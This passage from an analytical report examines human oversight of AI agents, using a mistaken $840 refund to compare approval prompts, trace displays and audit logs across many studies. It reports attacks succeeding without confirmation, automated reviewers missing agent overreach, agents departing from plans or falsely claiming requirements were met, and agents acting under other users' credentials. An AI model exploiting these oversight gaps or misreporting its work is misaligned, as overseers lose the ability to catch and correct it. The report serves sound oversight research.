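It would still miss some mistakes of this kind. The card has no field for an order number, so a $480 refund on the wrong order could pass without a warning. Matching text is also a crude way to trace a value. If the user had written "Refund $480 of the $840 on order 7731", the software would find 840 in the instruction and might accept a refund of $840. If the user had written "Refund the shipping cost", it would flag even the correct amount, because the instruction contains no figure.

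For each card, the software records the values from the form, the decision and whether the action went ahead. This adds the approval field missing from all three versions of the refund log, but in the paper's example the record doesn't identify who approved the action.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks. Across 293 trials with five models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without confirmation, 72% with a prompt based on the page's label, and never with the card. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without confirmation.

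In this test, a short program stood in for the person approving each action. Given the label-based prompt, it refused only if the prompt contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "pay", that wasn't in the user's request. Given the card, it refused every action marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software flagged or cancelled every attack that got as far as a commit, but the test didn't measure how often a person would read the warning and refuse.

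The software also didn't wrongly block any legitimate tasks, but the researchers had designed those tasks so that a correct check would let them through. For example, if a task involved an outside recipient or an amount, the user's instruction included it. Everyday requests like "refund the shipping cost", which don't state the amount, would probably produce more false warnings.

The evidence is also limited because only two of the five models, gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran all 24 scenarios, three times each. The other three ran part of the set once, in an earlier pilot. One passage in the paper gives the number of scenarios as ten rather than 24.

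The biggest restriction for computer-use agents is that the card depends on element actions. The agent in the test selects objects from a list, so the software can identify the button the agent is about to press and read the form. If an agent instead clicked at (812, 604), the software would first have to find the button at that position. A drawn canvas or a remote desktop may have no form to read. Irshad and colleagues leave agents that work from screenshots to future work.

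Even an ordinary web page may not provide everything the card needs. A "Refund in full" button might send only the order number and leave the amount to be calculated by the shop's server, so no field would contain 840 and the card would be incomplete. A button that sends the refund through a script instead of a form might not count as a commit under the published rules, in which case the person would see no card.

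### Approving a named call

For a named call, the software can take 7731 and 840 directly from the arguments instead of reconstructing the action from a form. It can then show these values to the user and send the same ones if the user approves. The other steps of the card are still useful because somebody needs to compare the amount with the instruction and make sure the call doesn't change after approval. If the call leaves out the amount, as a full refund can, the software has to look it up before asking for approval.

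In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to show people the arguments. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but combined the relevant events into a statement of what the action would do.

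| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the arguments, but they still approved 43%. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were hard to judge from the arguments alone because they depended on earlier steps. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the file contains the raw invoices.

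The 43% may therefore be too pessimistic for our refund, where the wrong amount appears in the call. But a reviewer would still need the user's instruction, which an employee who approves refunds all day might never have seen. In the study, only the third and fourth prompts included that instruction.

The result for the fourth prompt is promising but uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Participants also decided faster, which suggests that organising the facts saved them some work. The study was exploratory, and its participants were unpaid volunteers from social media.

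A statement of consequences also has to be right. In a test without participants, the monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on its statements could easily miss the rest.

### Approving a command or a script

Showing the exact arguments helps much less when the argument is a program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and identifies uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31. Some of these prompts contained long, complicated commands. Others contained short commands that were no clearer, such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

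The refund script shown earlier has the same problem, because it contains `total` rather than the figure 840. If the script contained a loop, one approval could authorise fifty refunds.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, that API calls and shell commands are often easier to audit than clicks but usually carry more direct authority. This is true of scripts, because approving one authorises everything it can do. But a named call can be narrow. For example, approving `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` authorises only one refund.

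Software can check some of what a script will do before asking a person to approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent. The reviewer examines any code that the agent writes to a file and then runs, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow something dangerous.

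This reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who asks for a pull request (a proposed code change) to be cleaned up hasn't necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten.

For payments, a simpler solution is to let scripts calculate amounts and search for orders but not issue refunds. A refund would require a separate named call, and the software would show the actual amount when asking for approval. This works only if the script can't also reach the refund page through the browser.

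### Approving by habit

Even a clear prompt doesn't help if people approve it without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts; the earlier post put the figure at 93%. The company calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a more informative controlled experiment from the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

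The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The drop over time fits with fatigue, but it could partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who approve everything quickly would get through more of them. Anthropic also published these results to support making automated review the default. Its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

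Many people turn permission prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips them. In the study of 290 reports, automatic approval was a factor in 80, and some users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

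The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went through, compared with about 40% in the group that approved each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under the rules.

Eighteen prompts is far fewer than the fifty or more in Anthropic's experiment, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may also approve an action because it seems sensible, even though they didn't ask for it. An $840 refund on an $840 order could look reasonable to somebody who had forgotten the instruction.

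Approval prompts accumulate faster with clicks than with named calls. If an operator required approval for every action, the refund would take seven prompts with clicks and one with a named call. The person approving would reach 50 prompts during the eighth refund with clicks, but not until the fiftieth with named calls. With clicks, six of the seven prompts for each refund would also be for harmless steps like selecting a search box, which would encourage the person to click "yes" without looking.

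An agent can also ask for approval of a plan at the start. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach. A plan to "refund the customer for order 7731" might not have mentioned the amount, in which case reviewing it wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

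Asking only before the commit seems better for refunds. With named calls, the operator can also have the software prompt only for refunds above a set limit. With a $500 limit, an employee would see a prompt for the $840 refund but not for hundreds of small ones, and would be more likely to read it. With clicks, the software could apply the same limit only if it recognised the final click as a refund and could read the amount from the page. In either case, overpayments on refunds within the limit would still go through without a prompt.

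## How well people find errors in a finished run

After the $840 refund has gone out, a reviewer may miss the mistake even if the trace contains everything needed to find it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people check finished work. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research computer-use agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

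Magentic-UI's trace is much more detailed than either refund log. It lists the planned steps, describes each action in words and summarises each group of actions. An icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot, and the run ends with a final answer and a summary.

### Wrong results in ordinary use

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check agents while multitasking. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

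| Task | Finished attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the pizza attempt that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the log's record that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Looking at the cart would have revealed the error. Three `add_to_cart` calls in a log could mislead a reader in the same way, because they show only what the agent requested.

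The agent's errors in the aquarium task were less visible. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

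These figures count wrong results, not just errors that people overlooked. Some participants saw a problem but couldn't fix it, and others accepted it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. The figure for the estimated youth price comes closest to a detection rate, but six cases are far too few to generalise from.

Nine of the twelve people found the text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors when the final answer contains no sign of them, as with a message like "Refund issued for order 7731".

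### Three ways to summarise a run

Since long traces put people off, the researchers next tried shorter displays. They made three kinds by hand:

- The flowchart draws the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation view explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open screenshots.
- The specification view lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent made. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the agent searched for Fridays.

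Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge whether the agent's answers were right. They could also say they had too little information. The full trace was always available next to the summary.

| View | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
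| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 verdicts. These counts are hard to compare across views because each view had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. One wrong answer in the specification view listed five gyms near a museum when only two met the conditions. One in the flowchart view linked to the wrong set of dog-genome files, which most people would probably find harder to check.

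The scoring was also uneven, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict on both of the citation view's wrong answers but on only one of the two for each of the other views. People spent longest with the specification view and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation view. Some of the specification view's advantage may come from this extra reading.

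Participants liked the full trace least of the displays, but it came first among the eight who were asked which display would best help them check an answer. People seem to know that they need detail to check an answer, even though they would rather not read it.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical". Participants were least accurate on wrong answers with the flowchart, which shows the process most prominently.

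A general description of the steps is often the same whether the run went right or wrong. "Find the order, enter the amount, issue the refund" fits a $480 refund and an $840 refund equally well. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of a claim, makes it possible to work out how little a reviewer learns from such a description:

odds after = odds before × P(reasonable steps | right result) / P(reasonable steps | wrong result)

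Suppose 80% of an agent's runs are right, and the steps look reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones (these figures are invented). Reasonable-looking steps are then about 1.12 times as likely in a right run as in a wrong one. Seeing them should raise a reviewer's confidence only from 80% to about 82%, so a reviewer who feels certain after reading the steps has given them far too much weight.

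Reading through the agent's steps catches some errors, particularly missing steps. When the agent was asked about hikes that parents had recommended, one participant saw that it never checked whether the reviewers had children. Another participant looked more closely wherever the agent approached the task differently than they would have. Neither method helps when the agent follows the expected steps but gets a detail wrong.

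Evidence on the screen can have the same effect. Four participants accepted wrong answers partly because the display contained supporting material. A screenshot of the refund form could reassure a reviewer who recognises the form, the order number and the button but doesn't compare the amount with the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues expect an agent's human-like steps to foster trust, but the Magentic-UI results suggest that familiar steps can also lead people to trust runs that went wrong. The seven refund clicks look sensible because they follow exactly the route a shop employee would take. The single line `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` gives reviewers less of a familiar sequence to trust and shows the amount clearly. But a chain of named calls that finds the order, reads its total and refunds it would look just as sensible as the clicks, so the problem probably depends more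 on how much detail people read than on the type of action.

### A better display and the same missed errors

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification view. It linked each requirement and assumption to highlighted passages in the trace and the screenshots. It marked a requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it.

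Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use the web freely and had to judge each answer either right or wrong.

The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The new interface had three main effects:

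- People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 (g = −0.65).
- Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18).
- People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.64 (g = 0.85).

The 95% confidence intervals for speed and accuracy include zero, and the one for confidence starts at 0.01, so none of these effects is secure. The averages in the paper do make it possible to work out how many verdicts of each kind people gave:

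| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught just over half of the wrong answers with either interface. They were slightly more accurate with the new interface only because two people using the ordinary trace rejected a right answer, while nobody using the new interface did.

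The change in confidence could matter more in practice. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a company could have sent the least confident approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. Each average for wrong answers comes from only eleven verdicts, so the pattern could be chance, but it is a reason to measure confidence when testing any new display.

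Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed in the trace to have met a requirement. In the refund case, if the agent had written "I refunded $480 as requested", the interface would have shown a tick next to "The refund is $480". Software that took the amount from the arguments of the named call, or from the shop's payment record, would have shown a red cross. The accuracy of such a checklist therefore depends on its source, and for the amount of a refund, a named call or a payment record is a much better source than the agent's text.

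Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. Omissions were a particular problem. One question asked which of Apple's directors had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. The agent named one person, but the correct answer had three. Screenshots can support the one name without showing anything about the other two. The researchers suggest that traces should also show failed searches and sources the agent never opened.

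The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% in the share of wrong answers caught, an experiment would need about 145 verdicts on wrong answers for each interface, even if every verdict were independent. This study had 24. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so people may catch fewer than 54% of wrong answers in routine work.

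### Tracing what the agent changed

The Magentic-UI participants mostly had to judge whether an answer was right. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer may have a more basic question about what it changed. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about this, from those with little technical background to experts who had deployed agents. The interviews centred on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant.

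Twelve of the 16 participants knew that a skill (an add-on that gives the agent new abilities) might be risky but couldn't say what specific harm it could do. Some thought of their documents and passwords but not of system settings or programs left running in the background. Participants often doubted that they could tell what an agent had changed, or whether uninstalling it would remove everything. They wanted warnings beforehand and a usable record afterwards. Peng and Li showed them rough sketches of such records during the interviews, which may have influenced their answers.

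From these interviews, Peng and Li designed AgentTrace, a display with five parts:

- The task timeline groups low-level operations into readable steps, such as "install dependencies", and puts them in order.
- The resource touch map lists the files, settings, websites, accounts and other things the agent used or altered.
- The permission and authority history records the tool, the account and the environment for each major step, and whether the user approved it.
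- The action provenance inspector links a step to whatever prompted it, such as the user's instruction, a web page or a skill's setup file.
- The persistent change summary lists what remains after the task, such as installed software or an open network port.

Twelve other people then tested a mock-up on three scenarios. In one, the agent completed its task but left a port open and a background process running. Participants answered factual questions, picked out risky actions and said what they would clean up. For comparison, they did the same with a chat-style summary and a simplified text log.

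| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found (out of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Clean-up score (out of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

These gains are much larger than those in the Magentic-UI study, probably in large part because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. A reviewer can answer "Did the agent open a port?" by finding the right line in the display, but judging whether an answer is complete or a refund is for the right amount requires information outside the list of actions. For the refund, the provenance part could show the user's instruction next to the $840, although some participants found that part less intuitive than the others.

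The comparison also favoured AgentTrace in some ways. The text log was simplified, so part of the gain may come from AgentTrace showing more information rather than presenting it better. Many of the questions were about things AgentTrace highlights, such as lasting changes. Participants saw the same three scenarios with both displays, so they could carry answers over from one to the other, even though the researchers varied the order. The paper also reports better "calibrated trust", but participants rated this themselves, and the researchers did not check whether confident participants were more often right. The paper is a submitted manuscript with a drafting note left in its results.

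AgentTrace would be harder to build for an agent that clicks, because its design relies on software being able to log actions together with the resources they affect. A command that edits a file usually names the file, but for a click the software would first have to identify the affected order, customer and payment.

### What developers check and what they skip

Programmers have had more practice than most people at reviewing agents' work. Their agents mainly act through code and commands, which leave logs with readable arguments. Of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025, 16 used agents several times a week for their jobs.

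Developers mostly checked the result, by going through the changed files in a diff tool, which shows which lines are new or different, and by running tests. Some asked another AI model to judge the code or had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through it. How much they checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

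What they skipped was mainly the agent's route to the result. One developer looked at the plan and the outcome and didn't care what happened in between. Dhanorkar and Passi describe four shortcuts that developers used in their reviews:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
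- They trusted the agent when they were out of their depth, for instance with an unfamiliar software library.

Relying on the plan is risky for the same reason as relying on a reasonable process. Agents also depart from their plans, as the phone agent Cai and colleagues tested sometimes did.

Tests are better evidence because they check the result, but they can only catch errors that somebody thought to test for. In our example, a test that checks whether order 7731 has a refund would pass, while one that compares the refund with $480 would correctly fail. Several of the developers said that this shortcut depends on the quality of the tests.

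A reviewer can read every line and still miss errors. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Developers also have to review the code again after each fix, because the agent may have changed something else.

These developers were not necessarily careless. Their agents' tasks were fairly small, and a diff shows exactly what changed, whether the agent edited the file by clicking in a text editor or by running a command. For a refund, the shop's payment record serves a similar purpose. Where such a record exists, a reviewer can often find the error without reading the agent's actions, so it matters less whether the agent used clicks or named calls. The difference matters more when the reviewer wants to know how the error happened, or when the agent's trace is the only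 record.

The interviews cover what developers say they do. Nobody planted errors in their projects to measure how many each shortcut would miss. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants had generous budgets and good tools. A shop manager who reviews refunds between other jobs could have quite different habits.

### The missing comparison between clicks and named calls

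None of these studies compares clicks with named calls. The Magentic-UI studies and the AgentTrace evaluation varied how a run was presented. Their participants mostly reviewed research questions and changes to a computer, and few tasks involved payments or messages. The 54% from the third Magentic-UI study is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of wrong refunds that people would catch with either type of log.

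Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that gives human reviewers the same task and the same errors and varies only whether the agent clicked or made named calls. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so such an experiment may exist elsewhere.

Several studies come close to testing whether people find errors more easily in a record of screen clicks or of API calls. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) asked 20 people questions about ten recorded runs of coding agents, including where an error was or what caused it. People did better and worked faster with a visual display than with the coding tool's own logs, but both showed the same actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them.

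Other researchers have varied the action space but measured the agent's performance. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, had agents do four kinds of task, such as finding a place in a 3D building or marking objects in a video. The agents used either a screen, mouse and keyboard or a text API, and the model, inputs and underlying operations were the same for both. Scores for the two interfaces differed by no more than four points out of 100, and the screen scored higher on two of the four kinds of task. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) also keeps the task, the agent and the verifier the same and changes only the interface.

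An experiment on reviewers would need pairs of runs that contain the same mistake, such as a refund of $840 instead of $480, with one run using screen clicks and the other using API calls. If agents succeed about equally often with both types of action, researchers can collect such pairs and show each reviewer one version. Studies of how people review other kinds of AI output offer useful methods. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) plants errors in an AI model's reasoning and asks people to pick the step where the error occurs, with "No error" and "I cannot determine" among the choices. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) plants plausible misreadings of the task, which are harder to spot than obvious blunders and more like the refund mistake.

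Such an experiment should include at least four records of each run: bare clicks, clicks with screenshots, actions on named buttons and fields, and named calls with their arguments. Reviewers would almost certainly find more errors with named calls than with bare clicks, but it is much harder to predict how named calls would compare with good screenshots. The experiment would need some mistakes that are visible in a call's arguments, such as a wrong amount, and some that are visible only on the screen, such as refunding an order that had already been refunded. It would also need enough correct runs to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms.

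## Establishing responsibility after an error

Eventually somebody at the shop notices that the customer received $840 instead of $480 and has to find out what went wrong. The shop may also have to show which person or program issued the refund, and that nobody has altered the records since.

### Following the amount

Suppose the user's message contained 480 but the shop's payment record contains 840. A good trace records what the model requested, what the software carried out, and what reached the shop's system. An investigator who reads these records in order can tell that the error entered after the last one with the right figure and no later than the first one with the wrong figure.

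If the model's request was to type 480 and the software typed 840, the software is faulty. If the form contained 480 when it reached the shop and the shop paid out $840, the fault is in the shop's system. In both of our refund logs, the agent's action already contains 840. Assuming those lines are the model's own requests, a fault in carrying them out can't explain the figure. An earlier fault could still explain it, for example if a missed click opened the wrong page and the agent read 840 there.

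The table lists six possible causes and the evidence that would separate them.

| Possible cause | Evidence with coordinate actions | Evidence with named calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | The user's full message, and reruns of it in a restored copy of the shop | The same |
| Misread screen | The screenshot the model received before typing the amount, and its text at that step | The stored result of the call that looked up the order, and the model's text |
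| Missed click | The position clicked, the object under it, and the contents of the form before the commit | None needed, because there is no click |
| Changed page | The times of the screenshot and the click, and the page as it was when the click arrived | The order's history between the lookup and the refund |
| Faulty tool | The model's request next to the mouse and keyboard events the software produced | The arguments next to the service's response and the payment record |
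| Careless approver | The prompt as displayed, who approved it, when, and how quickly | The same |

Named calls rule out missed clicks. They also make misreadings easier to check, because a stored response is text and an investigator can search it for 840. They don't help with an unclear instruction. Suppose the user had written, "She paid $840 and returned the $480 coat. Please refund order 7731." Most people would refund $480, but the user didn't state the amount to refund, and no record of the agent's actions would show that omission.

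The approver didn't produce the wrong figure but may have been able to stop it. They had no real chance to catch the mistake if the prompt showed only "Submit". If it showed the instruction next to "$840" and they approved within a second, they could have caught it, although an operator who had already sent them fifty prompts that day would share the blame. An investigator can't distinguish these cases if the log entry reads only "approved".

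Software can help find the evidence. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method for identifying the earlier messages and results that bear on a particular action. The method might link the 840 to an order total that the agent had read two steps earlier. According to the paper, such links describe the visible history but don't establish what happened inside the model or which person was responsible. The shop would know where the figure probably came from, but not why the model used it instead of the one in the instruction.

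### Whose name is on the refund

The shop's own system also has a log, and its entry might read "14:02, refund, order 7731, $840, m.ortiz". If the agent was working in a browser where an employee called Ortiz had already logged in, the system would have recorded the agent's refund under Ortiz's account.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that in ordinary software a button click or a submitted form is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wanted, whereas an agent interprets a loosely worded request and does the clicking itself. The entry in the shop's log looks the same, but it no longer shows that Ortiz chose the amount. She could be blamed for a refund she never saw, or a dishonest employee could issue a refund by hand and blame the agent.

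A named call can carry better information. Services usually require an access token, a temporary credential that the software sends with each call. The token can identify the agent separately from the person it acts for and limit which operations the agent may use. South recommends this kind of "on-behalf-of" arrangement because agents' actions currently often can't be told apart from their users' actions. If the shop's service also supported limits on amounts, a token that allowed refunds up to $500 would have stopped the $840 refund, whatever caused the mistake.

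*Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)*, documentation from the identity-software company Ping Identity, draws much the same contrast. Agents that call APIs have unique identities and narrow permissions, while agents that operate a screen log in with passwords or shared accounts and then have broad access. This fairly describes common practice, but the shop could instead create a staff account just for the agent, with a role that can issue only small refunds. The agent's clicks would then appear under its own name.

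Named calls don't always show who acted either. API services often log an agent's calls as the user's own unless the token names the agent, and if a whole office shares one key, the log can't show which person was involved. Identity can also be lost when agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools that many agents use. The agent identifies itself to an MCP server, which then makes its own request to the service, so the service might record only the server. South notes that the protocol hadn't fully standardised this second step, so developers often wrote their own solutions.

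In the worst case, a log of API calls identifies the wrong person. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that share a memory containing the logins of 99 simulated users. An agent working for one user can retrieve another user's login and act in that account. Every call then has a valid session token, and the log attributes the calls to someone who had nothing to do with the task. The user's identity is usually available to the agent when it saves a login, so developers could prevent some of these errors by storing the owner's name with the login.

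*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that have valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. It cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, and infers that about three-quarters of deployments may lack this kind of accountability. That estimate is probably too high, because the other 72% would include organisations that can trace actions in most but not all of their systems.

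### When several agents are involved

In a larger business, a customer-service agent might receive the complaint and pass it to a payments agent. For such systems, Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of actions for which an auditor can trace the whole chain of responsibility, from the user to the service that carried out the request. If the log contained only the payments agent's call, this refund would not count as traceable, however detailed the call was.

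*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, calls for every trace entry to identify who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, which tool was used and who authorized it. It warns in particular against summaries such as "the agent decided X". Such a summary would not show whether the customer-service agent chose the $840 or correctly passed on $480.

Adding links between records can make it much easier to identify the agent at fault after an incident. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compared the records that agent communication protocols keep by default with records that also connect each call to its consequences. Averaged over 15 combinations of protocol and type of risk, the F1 score (described earlier) rose from 29.7% to 95.5% with the added links. With the default records, the ANP protocol scored 0% throughout, while BCS, which has a central coordinator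 that keeps track of every agent, scored at least 80% on four of the five types of risk. These results come from the makers of the linking system, and better links wouldn't necessarily help with a single agent like the one in our refund.

Agents can also sign their actions with a private cryptographic key. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system for agents in China that uses these signatures to connect an action to an agent, and a separate credential to connect the agent to a person. According to the paper, effects outside the system still need conventional evidence. A signed refund request would show which agent made it, but the shop would still have to check its books to see how much it refunded.

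### Telling an agent's clicks from a person's

If Ortiz denies issuing the refund and the agent used her account, the shop could look at how the clicking and typing were done. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded mouse movements, scrolling and keystrokes. Seven browsing agents and 56 students used it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum.

The students moved the pointer continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. Some agents pasted their text all at once, and others pressed keys one by one with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds, far faster than any student. A classifier trained on this behaviour distinguished the agents from the students and from each other almost perfectly (F1 of 0.999).

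That figure comes from tasks the classifier had seen in training. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task held back from training, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding details of the browser and computer raised F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the students had used their own machines, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the researchers' equipment. The scores also count mistaking one agent for another as an error, though that mistake wouldn't matter to Ortiz.

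A second study points to a bigger problem for coordinate actions. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that a detector trained to sort visitors into humans and bots misclassified 39.1% of agent sessions as human. Adding a third category for agents removed these errors in their tests, but the detector was recognising traces of Playwright, the browser-automation software, rather than anything about AI. They expect that it would probably miss agents that use the operating system's own mouse and keyboard input. Many agents that click by screen position use this kind of input.

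Either method works only if the website recorded the mouse and keyboard events at the time. A shop that stores only the finished refund can't recover them. Even a confident result would show only that software did the clicking, not whether Ortiz had told the agent to do it, or for how much.

Agents can also identify themselves by signing their requests to a website, using a mechanism called Web Bot Auth. A signature is much stronger evidence than typing speed, but signing is voluntary, and several of the agents in the FP-Agent study don't do it. The free AI bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, fully blocked only one of the seven agents. Wang and colleagues think it was probably blocked because it identifies itself.

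### The Agent Flight Recorder

So far we have assumed that the records are genuine, but the operator usually keeps them and may have a reason to change them after an expensive mistake. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that makes such changes detectable.

The recorder sits between the agent and its tools and stores eight fields for each action. The table shows these fields for the refund, with invented values.

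| Field | What it stores | Final click | Named call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | `left_click(406, 302)` | `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` |
| Policy evaluation | The checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Click allowed | Over $500, ask a person |
| Human approval | Who approved, what they saw and when | None | m.ortiz, "Refund $840", 14:02 |
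| Execution | What the software actually ran | Click at (812, 604) | The call as sent |
| Effects | The result or error | "OK" | Refund record for $840 |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent used, and whether this was a test or live system | Hash of the last screenshot, live | Hash of the order lookup, live |
| Code provenance | Hashes that identify the versions of the agent and its tools | Version hashes | Version hashes |
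| Delegation provenance | The agent that requested the action, and its authority | None | None |

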